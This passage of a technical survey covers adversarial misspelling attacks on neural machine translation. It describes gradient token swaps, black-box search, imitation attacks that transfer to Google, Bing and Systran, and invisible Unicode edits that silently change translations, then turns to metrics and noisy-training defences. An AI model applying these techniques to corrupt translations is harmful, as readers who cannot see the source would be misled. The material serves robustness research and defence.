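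Because of BPE, a small change in spelling can cause a large change in the model's input. The fragments of a misspelled word do much less harm to a model that has learned to connect them with the intended word, and the gap between OPUS and GPT-3.5 suggests that training can teach a model to do much of this. A large language model's training data probably contains many more misspellings than a small translation model's, because it contains more text. However, OpenAI has not published what GPT-3.5 was trained on, and Peters and Martins do not settle which features of a model make it robust.

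A more direct test would give a single translation model both the misspelling *doctro*, which GPT-4o's tokeniser splits into *doct* and *ro*, and the correct word *doctor*, forcibly split into *doct* and *or*. Both inputs have two tokens, and neither contains the familiar token for *doctor*. If the model mistranslated only the misspelling, the wrong letter order would be the more likely cause, but if it mistranslated both, the split would be.

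## Character attacks on models that read subwords

HotFlip uses gradients to rank letter changes, but a model that reads subword tokens has no gradients for individual letters. An attacker can still misspell words, but has to find the damaging misspellings another way. Researchers have replaced whole tokens instead of letters, tried out misspellings and kept the most harmful, and trained a second network to decide which words to alter.

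### Where the gradient stops

*Extend Adversarial Policy Against Neural Machine Translation via Unknown Token* (Zou, Huang and Chen, 2025) uses the example sentence "I love eating pineapple and kiwifruit." The tokeniser splits *pineapple* into *pine* and *apple*. Swapping two letters to make *pienapple* replaces the token *pine* with two tokens, *pi* and *en*, and leaves *apple* unchanged.

HotFlip scores a letter substitution by comparing the vectors of the two letters, but a subword model has no letter vectors. The model's loss is J(T(x)), where x is the spelling and T is the tokeniser, whose output can only change in discrete steps. No model input lies halfway between *pine* and *pi* + *en*, so T has no useful derivative. The gradient can therefore be computed for the vector of *pine* but not for its letters.

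An attacker might try to treat the misspelling as a series of token replacements, just as HotFlip treats an inserted letter as a series of flips. HotFlip's series stops at the end of the word, but a sentence's tokens form a single sequence, so an extra token moves everything after it. If the full stop counts as a token, the misspelling *pienapple* changes seven positions, five of them only because unchanged tokens have moved one place to the right. The estimate would add up seven large steps, most of them unrelated to the typo.

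Editing a character can change how a word splits into subwords. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li et al., 2019) mentions this as an additional difficulty and leaves it for future work. *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* (Zou, Huang et al., 2019) warns that any edit that changes the tokens can invalidate a search guided by gradients.

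### Replacing whole tokens

The gradient can still compare one token with another at the same position. If eᵢ is the vector of the current token and e′ that of a possible replacement, Michel and colleagues score the replacement by

(e′ − eᵢ) · ∇L,

where ∇L is the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to eᵢ. This is HotFlip's score with tokens in place of letters. The attacker needs the model's parameters and a correct translation. After one forward and one backward pass, a single matrix multiplication scores every token at every position, at about the cost of computing the model's output scores.

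They also changed the loss that the attacker maximises from the log-loss to Σₜ log(1 − pₜ), where pₜ is the probability of the correct word at step t. HotFlip tends to give too little weight to words that the model predicts with near certainty, and the new loss reduces this problem. At a probability of 99%, the slope of the loss is 0.99 instead of 0.01. Words that the model already gets wrong have little influence on the attack, which makes sense because the attacker gains nothing more from them.

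Like HotFlip's word replacements, token replacements easily change the meaning of the source. One attack turned *Pourquoi faire cela ?* ("Why do this?") into *construisant faire cela?*, which begins with the French for "building". Michel and colleagues therefore tested two restrictions. The first allows only the ten tokens whose vectors are closest to the original's. The second allows only misspellings made by swapping letters inside the token, or by repeating its last letter if no swap works. For subword models, they then rejoined the text and tokenised it again, so that the model received the tokens a real typo would produce.

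With the second restriction, the program picks the letters to swap at random, so the gradient can at most help to choose which token to damage.

They judge an attack by comparing how much the source and the translation have changed. They measure both with chrF, a score from 0 to 100 based on short sequences of characters. They add the similarity between the clean and altered sources to the percentage fall in the translation's score. A sum above 100 means the translation has lost more than the source. The table gives their results for a subword transformer translating TED talks from German into English, after three replacements per sentence.

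| Allowed replacements | Source similarity | Fall in translation score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any token | 71.5 | 25.1 | 96.6 |
| Ten nearest tokens | 75.9 | 18.6 | 94.5 |
| Swapped letters | 87.1 | 18.4 | 105.5 |

Only the letter swaps have a sum above 100, and the same is true for French and Czech. In German, a word-level transformer lost more from letter swaps (23.2%), so subwords give some protection compared with whole words. The sums are a rough guide, because a swap leaves most of a sentence's character sequences intact and chrF therefore rates it as mild. On sentences with swapped letters, chrF's correlation with human judgements of meaning was only 0.38.

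### Trying misspellings and keeping the worst

An attacker can avoid the tokeniser problem by writing a misspelling, running the whole system on it and measuring the result. Each measurement is exact no matter how the misspelling changes the tokens. Charmer, described with HotFlip's missed edits, works this way when the attacker can compute the loss. Users of a translation service usually see only the translation, but an attacker can search for misspellings using that alone.

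In *Bad Characters* (2021), Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues searched for character edits that change an English–French transformer's translations. Their program starts with 32 random sets of edits to a sentence and translates each altered version. It then repeatedly combines parts of existing sets into new ones, and keeps a new set if it changes the translation at least as much as the one it would replace. They measure the change by the number of single-character edits needed to turn the original sentence's translation into the altered sentence's, so the attacker needs no reference translation.

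With up to ten rounds, the search needs about 350 translations per sentence, and it took 432 seconds on average. This is slow, but testing every possible edit would take far more translations. Because the search doesn't test them all, it may miss the worst edits, and Boucher and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

### Transfer to commercial translators

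A third option is to build a copy of the service and attack the copy. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) did this with the English–German systems of Google, Bing and Systran. They collected each system's translations of about 4.5 million English sentences and trained a transformer to reproduce them. On news text, each copy scored within 0.6 BLEU points of the original.

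They had full access to the copies, so they could use gradients to estimate which token replacements would work best. Because this estimate is imperfect, they ran the copy on the 50 highest-ranked replacements at each position and kept the best. A 20-token sentence takes about 1,000 runs for each replacement made, none of which uses the commercial service.

Wallace and colleagues tried to change a German word in the translation into its opposite. They tested 200 sentences, then submitted the successful ones to the original systems. The last column is the product of the other two.

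| System | Attack worked on the copy | Of those, also worked on the original | Share of all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 87.5% | 22% | 19% |
| Bing | 79.5% | 12% | 10% |
| Systran | 77.0% | 23% | 18% |

Attacks transfer partly because translation models resemble each other even without imitation. When Wallace and colleagues built attacks on an ordinary model trained on public data, 8.8% also worked on Google's system, about half the rate for attacks built on an imitation of that system.

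In one of their examples, a speaker calls for help because "it's over 100°F". Google translated this correctly into German. When one digit was changed to make it 102°F, the translation gave the temperature as 22 °C, a pleasant 72°F. The altered English sentence still clearly described dangerous heat.

Not every successful attack caused as clear an error as this one. The attack replaced 10% to 13% of the tokens, and the new ones did not have to preserve the meaning. Wallace and colleagues only prevented the attacker from inserting the English for the opposite word or a synonym of it. Some of the altered sentences may have meant something different, so the rates in the table probably overstate how often the services made a mistake. The rates also describe the systems as of April 2020. Wallace and colleagues reported the weaknesses to all three companies.

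### Learning which words to misspell

Searching from scratch for every sentence takes a lot of computation. Zou and colleagues trained a network, called the agent, to attack a particular translation model by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. The agent goes through the source from left to right and either keeps each token or replaces it with one that has a similar vector. When it reaches the end, the system splits the altered text into tokens again and translates it. The further the BLEU score falls, the larger the agent's reward. Because the reward comes from the finished translation, no gradient needs to pass through the tokeniser.

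A second network, the discriminator, checks at each step whether the altered source still matches the reference translation. If it rejects a sentence, the agent receives no further reward for it. Training requires a large parallel corpus and many runs of the translation model, but the trained agent can attack new sentences without reference translations.

On Chinese news, the learned attacker lowered a BPE transformer's BLEU score from 44.06 to 35.48. Human raters gave the altered sources 3.79 out of 5 for preserving the original meaning. The gradient method from Michel and colleagues did about as well, with a BLEU score of 35.52 and a rating of 3.88, so the learned attacker's advantage over it is speed. Random character edits lowered the BLEU score slightly further, to 34.44, but their rating for preserving meaning was only 1.45.

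This attacker mostly replaced tokens and did not cover ordinary misspellings. In 2025, Zou and colleagues added these with a method called DexChar. For every token, the agent can now also choose to have a program write a misspelling that is not in the model's vocabulary. The program uses a character that sounds the same if it has one. Otherwise, it swaps neighbouring letters in longer words, and in short words it replaces a letter with one that looks similar or is next to it on the keyboard. If these fail, it repeats a letter. It never deletes letters, because Zou and colleagues thought deletions would harm the meaning too much.

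The discriminator is also a network that reads tokens, so it tended to reject readable typos because they changed the tokens so much. Zou and colleagues therefore misspelled some of the correct sentence pairs in its training data and still labelled them as matches. The share of misspelled pairs depends on the discriminator's accuracy. If the accuracy is five percentage points above a set threshold, the program misspells 5% of the pairs, and below the threshold it misspells none.

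They tested DexChar on transformers that translate between English and German and between English and Chinese. They measured the damage with BLEURT, a trained score similar to COMET, and asked GPT-3.5 whether each altered source still matched the reference. Each cell in the table gives the BLEURT points lost, followed by the share of sources that still matched. The random attacker misspells each token with 20% probability.

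| Direction | Clean score | Random misspellings | Learned, mostly tokens | DexChar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 70.4 | 42.5 / 42% | 38.3 / 89% | 48.7 / 91% |
| German–English | 70.9 | 40.7 / 48% | 29.2 / 90% | 42.5 / 89% |
| English–Chinese | 66.8 | 38.6 / 63% | 22.7 / 74% | 41.0 / 80% |
| Chinese–English | 60.4 | 24.0 / 62% | 13.3 / 92% | 23.9 / 91% |

DexChar did more damage than the earlier learned attacker in all four translation directions, while preserving the meaning about as often or more often. The two edited similar amounts of text; for English into German, their figures for damage per edit imply that both altered about one word in seven. These results are good evidence that misspellings expose weaknesses that token replacement misses. Zou and colleagues repeated the test with two other kinds of vocabulary and token vectors, and DexChar did more damage in 11 of the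 12 comparisons. The exception was Chinese into English with vectors from mBART, a multilingual language model.

DexChar's main advantage over random misspellings is that it preserves meaning better, apparently because of which words it alters. In Chinese, it altered place names and expressions of time more often than the earlier attacker did, and numbers and conjunctions less often. Surprisingly, only 42% of the randomly misspelled English sources were still judged to match the originals in meaning, though the typos affected only about one word in eight. Human raters checked 100 pairs from every experiment and agreed with nearly all of GPT-3.5's answers, but a yes-or-no question is a coarse test of meaning.

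The vocabularies may also have made these models unusually fragile. At least some of the models replace every token outside the most frequent 30,000 or 50,000 with a single unknown symbol, so a misspelling that produces such a token removes information that a model with a complete vocabulary would still receive. Once trained, DexChar generated its examples over 200 times faster than the gradient method.

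### A more favourable result

Burnyshev, Kostenok and Zaytsev (2023), in *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks*, reach a more reassuring conclusion. They attacked two transformer systems, Marian and mBART, mainly translating from English into Russian. One attack used gradients to choose replacement tokens, with limits on how much the meaning could change. Another followed the gradient of a BLEU score predicted by extra layers trained for that purpose. A third made random typing errors.

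Burnyshev and colleagues found that the translation generally changed about as much as the source did, and concluded that such models are only slightly vulnerable. Attacks on characters were the most effective. Measured by chrF on a scale from 0 to 1, random character errors reduced the similarity between the original and attacked translations by 0.25 more than the similarity between the sources. The difference was 0.13 for the gradient attack and 0.09 for the attack on predicted BLEU. They suggest that simple character edits do so much harm because the edits break up the tokens.

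This is consistent with the large losses that Zou and colleagues report for DexChar, because the two measures differ. Zou and colleagues count the whole fall in quality as long as GPT-3.5 accepts the source. Burnyshev and colleagues first subtract the change in the source, and a harmless typo can register as a substantial change in their scores. In BLEU, for instance, a word with two swapped letters counts as a completely different word. Subtracting such a large change makes the model look more robust than it would to a reader who hardly noticed the typo.

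Their test also gives little weight to which word is mistranslated. In one example, the gradient attack changed *gallon* to *ormoneon*, and the Russian translation had "hormone" in place of "gallon". One word changed in the source and roughly one in the translation, so by this test the model appears to have coped well. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' controlled and targeted attacks, this kind of error counts as a successful attack.

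However, the character attack in their sample changes the text heavily. It turned "Cars get many more miles to the gallon" into "arCs egt myna emro ielsm to het gllnoa", and the model mostly copied the scrambled words into its output. We can infer little from a low score on such a sentence about the effect of changing one well-chosen letter. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the one in the title. These models resist token replacements fairly well when the meaning has to stay the same, but they are weaker against misspellings. None of these experiments tested an attack on a large language model used as a translator.

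### Edits that no reader can see

The attacks described so far all visibly change the source text, but Boucher and colleagues used their search to find edits that a reader can't see. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, includes some characters that take up no space on the screen and others that look the same, such as the Latin and Cyrillic letters *a*. Inserting an invisible character or replacing a letter with a lookalike changes the model's input but not what a person sees.

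One English–French test used invisible characters to alter the sentence "And I think about my father." The BLEU scores compare each translation with the reference, *Et je pense à mon père*.

| Invisible characters | BLEU | What the French translation says |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | And I think about my father |
| 1 | 19.3 | And I think it is the end of the line for my father |
| 2 | 12.4 | And I think that worry about my body fat worries him or her |
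| 3 | 1.9 | One person's soul must not be confused with another's |
| 4 | 1.9 | "parent" over and over, with "I think that a" in the middle |
| 5 | 0.9 | "And" over and over |

The first two errors probably come from how the invisible characters split the words. In the first, *about* becomes *a* and *bout*, which is French for "end", and the translation contains the phrase *un bout de course*. In the second, *father* becomes *fat* and *her*. The first three altered translations are fluent enough that someone who reads only French might believe them, but the last two are obviously broken.

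This is close to the test proposed at the end of the previous section, because it changes the tokens but leaves all the letters correct and in order. However, it does not isolate the effect of the split, because the invisible character usually reaches the model as an unknown symbol, which may itself do harm.

Boucher and colleagues tested 500 sentences with up to five edits each. They report that one edit can significantly reduce a vulnerable model's performance and that three can make most models useless. They then altered 20 short sentences to attack the translation services of Google and Microsoft. Edits chosen to mislead one service also lowered the other's scores, although 20 sentences are too few to estimate how often this happens. *Invisible Threats* (2023), a study of text-recognition systems, cites a separate attack, ZeW, that used zero-width characters to make Google Translate produce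 wrong results.

Invisible characters had no effect on three of the classifiers that Boucher and colleagues tested, probably because the tokeniser discarded these characters or the training text already contained them. Look-alike letters still worked on these classifiers.

Another kind of edit uses hidden control characters to display text in a different order from the one in which it is stored. A reader sees an instruction to send money to account 1234, but the stored digits are 4321, so the French translation gives 4321. The model has translated its input correctly. The error comes from the mismatch between the stored and displayed text, so training on misspelled sentences would not remove it.

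These attacks are easier to block than ordinary typos. A program can delete invisible characters before translation, since they rarely affect the meaning. Boucher and colleagues also tried turning the text into an image and reading it back with text-recognition software. This stopped every attack in their test that used invisible, reordering or deleting characters, and most that used look-alike letters. However, recognition errors lowered the BLEU score on clean text by 6.2%. Neither method helps with *pienapple*, which contains only ordinary, visible letters.

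## From a misread word to a wrong meaning

A translation model represents a misspelled word such as *pienapple* as one or more vectors, which the encoder processes before the decoder produces the translation. Each of these three stages can reduce the error or make it worse. If none of them recovers the intended word, the result ranges from a source word left untranslated to a fluent sentence about something else.

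### Which word the vector resembles

A charCNN model computes a vector for any string of letters, so an experimenter can check which real words a misspelling resembles. Ebrahimi and colleagues did this with their news classifier by taking each altered word's vector just before the recurrent layers and looking for the vocabulary words whose vectors pointed in the most similar direction.

| Original | Altered | Nearest words |
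|---|---|---|
| past | pas!t | pasturing, pasture, pastor, Task |
| local | loral | moral, Moral, coral, morals |
| Alps | llps | lips, laps, legs, slips |
| talk | taln | tall, tale, tales, talent |
| lowered | owered | powered, empowered, owed, overpowered |
| actor | actr | act, acting, actress, acts |

The original word is not among the five nearest words in any of these cases. Adding one exclamation mark to *past* leaves its vector closer to *pasturing* than to *past*, and one flip moves *local* towards *moral*. Most of the neighbours resemble the altered word in spelling but are unrelated to the original in meaning. The exception is *actr*, whose neighbours still concern acting, so misreading it might do little harm.

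Ebrahimi and colleagues picked these words because the original word had dropped out of the top five. They write that a single edit often has this effect but give no frequency. The vectors also come from a classifier trained only to identify an article's topic, and in a translation model the vectors for words like *local* and *moral* may be further apart.

These vectors represent each word in isolation. A person who reads "the loral newspaper" uses "newspaper" to correct "loral", and an encoder has the same information.

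### What the encoder does with a wrong word

Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*, looked for this kind of correction inside four translation models: OPUS and the multilingual systems NLLB, M2M100 and mBART. They studied grammatical errors rather than typos, giving each English or French sentence from European Parliament debates one wrong article, one wrong preposition, or one noun switched between singular and plural.

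They made two measurements at every layer of the encoder. The first used a probe, a simple classifier that tries to tell from a word's vector whether the word is grammatically correct. If the probe succeeds, the vector contains that information. The second was the distance between the wrong words and the correct ones,

distance = 1 − CKA(W̃, W),

where W̃ holds the vectors of the wrong words, W holds the vectors of the correct words from the clean sentences, and CKA (centred kernel alignment) is a measure of similarity between 0 and 1.

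The probes generally improved over the first half of the layers and then levelled off. The distance generally shrank from layer to layer, although for prepositions it grew again near the end. Issam and colleagues conclude that the encoder first detects the error and then corrects it by moving the word's vector towards the correct form.

The shrinking distance is weak evidence by itself. As Issam and colleagues acknowledge, the wrong word and the right one have the same grammatical function and the same neighbours, and every layer mixes in more of those neighbours, so the two vectors would probably converge anyway. Their more convincing evidence comes from training one copy of each model further on sentences with errors and another on the clean versions of the same sentences. In English-to-Spanish translation, a wrong article lowered the original NLLB's COMET score by 0.74 points. The drop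 was 0.68 points for the copy trained on clean text and 0.01 for the copy trained on errors.

In the copies trained on errors, the distance fell almost to zero in most cases, and the probes did worse in the deeper layers. Both results would be expected if the encoder had removed the error from the vector. Training only the encoder made a model about as robust as training the whole model, but training only the decoder did not, so most of the repair seems to happen in the encoder.

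The repair depends on clues in the rest of the sentence. The best probes detected errors in noun number much better in French (an F1 score of 0.84) than in English (0.48). French articles and adjectives also show whether a noun is plural, while English ones mostly do not. Issam and colleagues also switched off the model's attention heads (the parallel attention calculations within a layer) one at a time to identify those that move a wrong word's vector towards the correct one. For a wrong English article, these heads attend mainly to adjectives and nouns, which determine the choice between *a* and *an*.

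The same may happen with misspellings, but Issam and colleagues did not test any. A typo should be easier to detect than a wrong article, because the result is usually not a word. But it can be much harder to correct, because English has only a few articles, whereas a damaged name such as *Afuiguste* could stand for thousands of names, and the sentence often contains no clue to the right one.

### How the error spreads

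A damaged source can affect an output word directly or through the words the decoder has already generated. Niu, Mathur and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation* where changing one letter alters nearly the whole translation. Their system translated the Finnish *Se kyllä tuntuu sangen luultavalta* as "It certainly seems very likely". When they changed *tuntuu* ("seems") to *tumtuu*, the translation became "It will probably darken quite probably".

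The word "darken" clearly comes from *tummuu* ("darkens"), which is also one letter away from *tumtuu*. The other changes are harder to explain. The source still contains *kyllä* ("certainly"), but the translation now has "will probably" instead. The decoder writes from left to right, so "darken" cannot have influenced the words before it. The misspelling must have affected them through the encoder or attention. After "will probably", however, the decoder had to produce a verb that could follow it, and "darken" fits.

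Errors near the start of a sentence may do more damage because more of the translation is still to come. *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (2022) describes a test with 200 Romanian sentences that a model had translated well into English. Inserting an unknown-word symbol greatly lowered the BLEU score, but it did less harm the later it appeared in the sentence. Inserting a common Romanian word in the same positions did less harm than the symbol. The test only approximates a typo, because the insertions left every original word in the source.

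### Kinds of wrong translation

Most of the resulting errors fall into a few types. The table has an example of each, some of them from earlier sections.

| Type of error | Change to the source | Effect on the translation |
|---|---|---|
| Word copied | menu → mneu | the German text contains *Mneu* |
| Word dropped | Juillet → Jiullet | "July 1969" becomes "1969" |
| Plausible wrong word | tuntuu → tumtuu | "seems" becomes "darken" |
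| Name changed | Auguste → Afuiguste | "Augustine" becomes "Rutgers" |
| Negation added | on → no | the German text contains *nicht* ("not") |
| Text detached from the source | three invisible characters in "And I think about my father" | the French text says that one person's soul must not be confused with another's |

A copied word is the easiest error to notice. A reader who sees *Mneu* in a complaint about a restaurant bill can probably guess what it means. Dropped words are harder to notice. Michel and colleagues swapped letters in two words of *C'était en Juillet 1969* ("This was in July 1969"), and their model produced "This is. in 1969." The stray full stop suggests something went wrong, but the reader cannot tell that the source named a month.

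Changed names and negations can leave no trace at all, because the new sentence is often as grammatical as the old one.

### Text detached from the source

*Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) uses "hallucinations" for translations that are "completely untethered from the source material". When a small change to the source causes one, researchers call it a hallucination under perturbation. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt tested which sentences are most prone to hallucinations under perturbation in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2021).

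Their detection method translates a sentence and checks that the result resembles the reference, scoring above 0.09 on a version of BLEU that runs from 0 to 1. It then adds one common word to the beginning of the source and translates again. The new translation counts as a hallucination if its overlap with the old one is below 0.01, meaning that the two share almost no wording.

Raunak and colleagues suspected that this happens mainly with sentences the model has memorised. To measure memorisation, they trained ten small German–English transformers on different random selections from the same 160,000 sentence pairs. For each pair i they calculated

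mem(i) = average score of the models trained on i − average score of the others.

A high value means that a model translates the sentence well only if it has seen it in training. They took the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 random others, and tried 30 common words at the start of each.

| Sentences | Hallucinated at least once | Hallucinations in 3,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 most memorised | 51 | 431 |
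| 100 random | 1 | 1 |

The difference depends partly on the score used to calculate memorisation, which is chrF in the table. With BLEU, the figures for sentences that produced at least one hallucination were 42 and 2. When only a perfect translation counted, they were 8 and 4, so the difference almost disappeared.

A plausible explanation is that the model has learned to recall the whole translation of a memorised sentence instead of building it from the words, and the extra word disrupts the recall. The attention weights fit this explanation. On memorised sentences the decoder attended mainly to fewer source positions, and the last source token received 35% of the weight, compared with 25% for the random sentences. Earlier researchers had found similarly rigid attention in hallucinated translations.

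These sentences all came from the training text, and the edit was an extra word, so someone who mistypes a new sentence may run a much smaller risk. But misspellings can have the same effect. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) describes a collection of English sentences whose Chinese translations became hallucinations after a small edit. Misspellings caused 623 of the hallucinations, inserted words caused 1,307, and capitalising the first letters of some words caused 270. These counts do not show how often a typo leads to a hallucination.

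*Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) also names misspellings as a possible trigger, but defines this kind of hallucination as a large drop in quality after a slight edit. A translation that keeps half of its old wording but reverses the meaning could count under this definition but not under Raunak and colleagues' method, because it overlaps too much with the old translation.

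### Fluent errors

Most people who use a translation cannot read the source, so they can only judge the translation by whether it reads well and makes sense. Peters and Martins used the perplexity of GPT-2, an older English language model, to measure how well translations read as the number of swapped letters in the source increased. Perplexity is low when the model predicts each next word well, as it usually does in fluent text.

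NLLB and GPT-3.5 still translated French into fluent English as the number of misspelled words rose. GPT-3.5's translations also kept most of their quality, so most of them were presumably correct. NLLB's translations lost much more quality but remained fluent, so a reader would have had little warning that they were getting worse. Perplexity is only a rough measure of fluency, since repetitive text is also easy to predict.

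When older systems copied scrambled words into their output, readers could at least see the errors. But the GDELT Project's *Experiments With Machine Translation* describes an invented translation from a language with little training data that would have seemed "nearly flawless" to anyone who did not know the source sentence.

Raunak and colleagues give a similar example, although they did not edit the source. They had added mismatched sentence pairs to some of their models' training text to see what kinds of hallucination would result. The German source says that a problem can only be detected through intensive checks, but the translation begins "blood alone moves the wheel of history". The translation is grammatical, so only its oddness would make a reader suspicious.

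### The "good morning" arrest

In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker because of a mistranslated Facebook post. He had posted a photo of himself next to a bulldozer, captioned "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook automatically translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. The newspaper Haaretz reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. The Express Tribune's *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017), based on an AFP report, adds that the police confirmed only that they had arrested the man by mistake and then released him.

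Accounts of this case often attribute the error to a single letter. Magid (2017), in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post*, writes that the colloquial Arabic for "good morning to you all" differs from "hurt them" by one letter, but does not name a source. Alphr's *Man arrested because of a Facebook mistranslation* (2017) garbles the claim by comparing the Arabic phrase with the Hebrew for "attack them". Those two phrases can't be one letter apart because Arabic and Hebrew have different alphabets.

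Facebook did not confirm the explanation. In an apology quoted by the AI Incident Database, a Facebook engineering manager said only that the company's systems "made an error" and had misinterpreted the post. Privacy International's *Facebook auto-translation AI error results in Palestinian man's arrest* points instead to the difficulty of translating Arabic's many dialects.

The most detailed explanations of Facebook's mistranslation are in readers' comments on Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017). Arabic is usually written without short vowels, and in Latin letters the caption would be *yṣbḥhm*, a colloquial greeting that literally wishes someone a good morning. Changing one letter gives *yḏbḥhm* ("he will slaughter them"), but one commenter objected that Facebook's translation was "hurt", not "slaughter". Leaving out one letter gives *yṣbhm*, which fits better because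 it can mean "hurt them". The error could also have occurred without any confusion of letters, because an Arabic dictionary lists "to attack in the morning" as a rare meaning of the verb in the greeting.

All of these are guesses by people outside Facebook. The worker had not made a typo, so if the system confused two words, it mistook a dialect word for a more familiar one. The case is good evidence of the harm a fluent mistranslation can do, but not of how translation systems respond to misspellings.

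### Measuring consistency

If a reader would take a clean sentence and a misspelled one to mean the same, their translations should also mean the same. A difference in meaning between the translations is a semantic inconsistency. Researchers compare the two translations automatically in several ways. In the formulas below, x_c is the clean source and y_c its translation, x_n is the misspelled source and y_n its translation, and y is a human reference.

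Niu and colleagues define robustness as the share of quality that a system keeps:

ROBUST = TQ(y_n, y) / TQ(y_c, y),

where TQ is any score of translation quality, such as BLEU. Suppose one system falls from 40 to 38 BLEU points and another stays at 37. The first is still the better choice for misspelled text, but its robustness is 0.95 and the second system's is 1. *Pseudo-Label Training and Model Inertia in Neural Machine Translation* (2023) subtracts the two scores instead of dividing them, so a perfectly robust system scores 0.

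Both versions need a reference translation. Niu and colleagues' second measure, consistency, compares the two outputs directly. BLEU can change when the two texts trade places, so they calculate it in both directions and take the harmonic mean:

CONSIS = 2ab / (a + b), with a = BLEU(y_n, y_c) and b = BLEU(y_c, y_n).

Peters and Martins needed measures of this kind for social media posts that had hand-corrected versions but no reference translations. They used three:

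faux-BLEU = BLEU(y_n, y_c)

faux-COMET = COMET(y_n, y_c)

ΔQE = QE(x_c, y_c) − QE(x_c, y_n).

The first two treat the translation of the clean source as the reference. The third uses COMETKiwi, a metric related to COMET that estimates quality from the source and the translation alone. It rates both translations against the clean source, and a result near zero means the misspellings made little difference to quality.

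The measures based on BLEU are poor at detecting changes in meaning. Suppose the translation of the clean source is "Do not take this medicine with food". The table compares it with two invented translations of a misspelled source.

| Translation of the misspelled source | Meaning | faux-BLEU | CONSIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never take this medicine with food | same | 64.3 | 62.9 |
| Do take this medicine with food | opposite | 67.3 | 65.8 |

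The dangerous translation scores higher than the harmless paraphrase because it shares one more word with the original. COMET can recognise paraphrases, so faux-COMET should do better here.

Niu and colleagues point out that a consistent system is robust, but the reverse need not hold, because a sentence can have several good translations. In their experiments, the two measures still agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 within each language pair as the amount of noise varied.

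However, consistency scores from different language pairs are not comparable. With 10% of the English words misspelled, Niu and colleagues' BPE models kept 74% of their BLEU score when translating into either German or Finnish, but their consistency was 60.6 for German and 52.8 for Finnish. Finnish words have many endings, and BLEU counts a word with a changed ending as a different word, which may explain part of the difference in consistency.

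Comparisons between outputs cannot detect an error that was already in the translation of the clean text. A system that translated every sentence as "Good morning" would have a perfect faux-BLEU score and a ΔQE of zero, so these measures are useful only alongside a test of quality on clean text.

### Comparing the damage on both sides

Michel and colleagues argue that a successful attack must preserve the meaning of the source and destroy the meaning of the translation. Changing "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly" does not count, because it changes the meaning of the source. The previous section used sums based on this criterion, and the full definition shows where they can go wrong.

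Let s_src be the similarity between the clean and altered sources, and s_tgt the similarity between a translation and the reference, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The relative loss in the translation is

d_tgt = (s_tgt(clean) − s_tgt(altered)) / s_tgt(clean),

or zero if the altered source gets an equally good or better translation. The attack succeeds if

s_src + d_tgt > 1, which is the same as d_tgt > 1 − s_src.

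The right-hand side, 1 − s_src, is how much the source has changed. Dividing by the clean score makes it possible to compare languages that are easy to translate with languages that are hard.

One of their attacks misspelled three words in a French sentence about people who reinvest money in lawsuits. *Ils*, *directement* and *engageant* became *Ilss*, *dierctement* and *engagaent*. The chrF similarity between the original and altered sentences was 0.81. The model had translated the original, rather badly, as "They direct it directly by engaging more cases". It translated the altered sentence as "de plus.", which is French and meaningless to an English reader. The relative loss in the translation was 0.84. Adding this to the source similarity gives 1.65, far above the threshold.

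The sentence about July 1969 has a sum of only 0.54, so the attack on it counts as a failure. Both terms in the sum are misleading. The source similarity is 0.54 because two swaps affect a large part of such a short sentence, although a French reader would easily understand *C'étiat en Jiullet 1969*. The loss in the translation is zero, even though the month is missing. A closer match in the opening words probably offset that omission, since the broken translation and the reference both begin "This is", whereas the correct translation of the clean source begins "This was".

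The problem is chrF, not the criterion. Michel and colleagues also had people rate the similarity of sentence pairs from 0 ("completely different" or meaningless) to 5 (the same meaning in well-formed language). A rating of 2 means that some key information differs, which fits the loss of "July". The correlation between chrF and these ratings was 0.59 for French sources and 0.50 for English translations, compared with 0.42 and 0.36 for BLEU. Michel and colleagues therefore chose chrF as the best of the automatic measures they tried.

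The framework also lets experimenters choose a measure that suits their purpose. An experimenter who cares about one word can define s_tgt as 1 if the translation contains that word and 0 otherwise. If the word were "July", d_tgt for the 1969 sentence would be 1, the sum would be 1.54, and the attack would count as a success.

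## Training on misspelled text and correcting the source

A developer can protect a translation system from misspellings by training the model on misspelled sentences, or by running a spelling corrector on each sentence before the model translates it.

In noisy training, the developer misspells source sentences in the training data but leaves their translations unchanged. For example, *trafen sich* may become *tarfen sich* while the English still has "met". Adversarial training is a version of this in which an attack picks the edits that harm the model most. The attack has to run repeatedly during training because the model's weaknesses change as it learns.

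The three main recipes differ in how much of the text they misspell and how often they choose new errors.

| Recipe | Words misspelled | Choice of error | When chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belinkov and Bisk | all that the noise rule covers | random, or from a list of human errors | once, before training |
| Ebrahimi and colleagues | every word, with clean text added | by gradient | in every pass through the text |
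| Karpukhin and colleagues | about four in ten | random | in every pass through the text |

### Learning one kind of error

For each kind of noise, Belinkov and Bisk made one misspelled copy of their training text and trained a charCNN model on that copy alone. The table gives BLEU scores for French. Its last two rows are for models trained on several kinds of noise, with one kind drawn at random for each sentence.

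| Training text | Clean | Swap | Rand | Key | Nat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.54 | 10.52 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| Swap | 39.01 | 42.56 | 2.72 | 4.85 | 16.43 |
| Rand | 39.53 | 39.46 | 39.73 | 3.11 | 16.63 |
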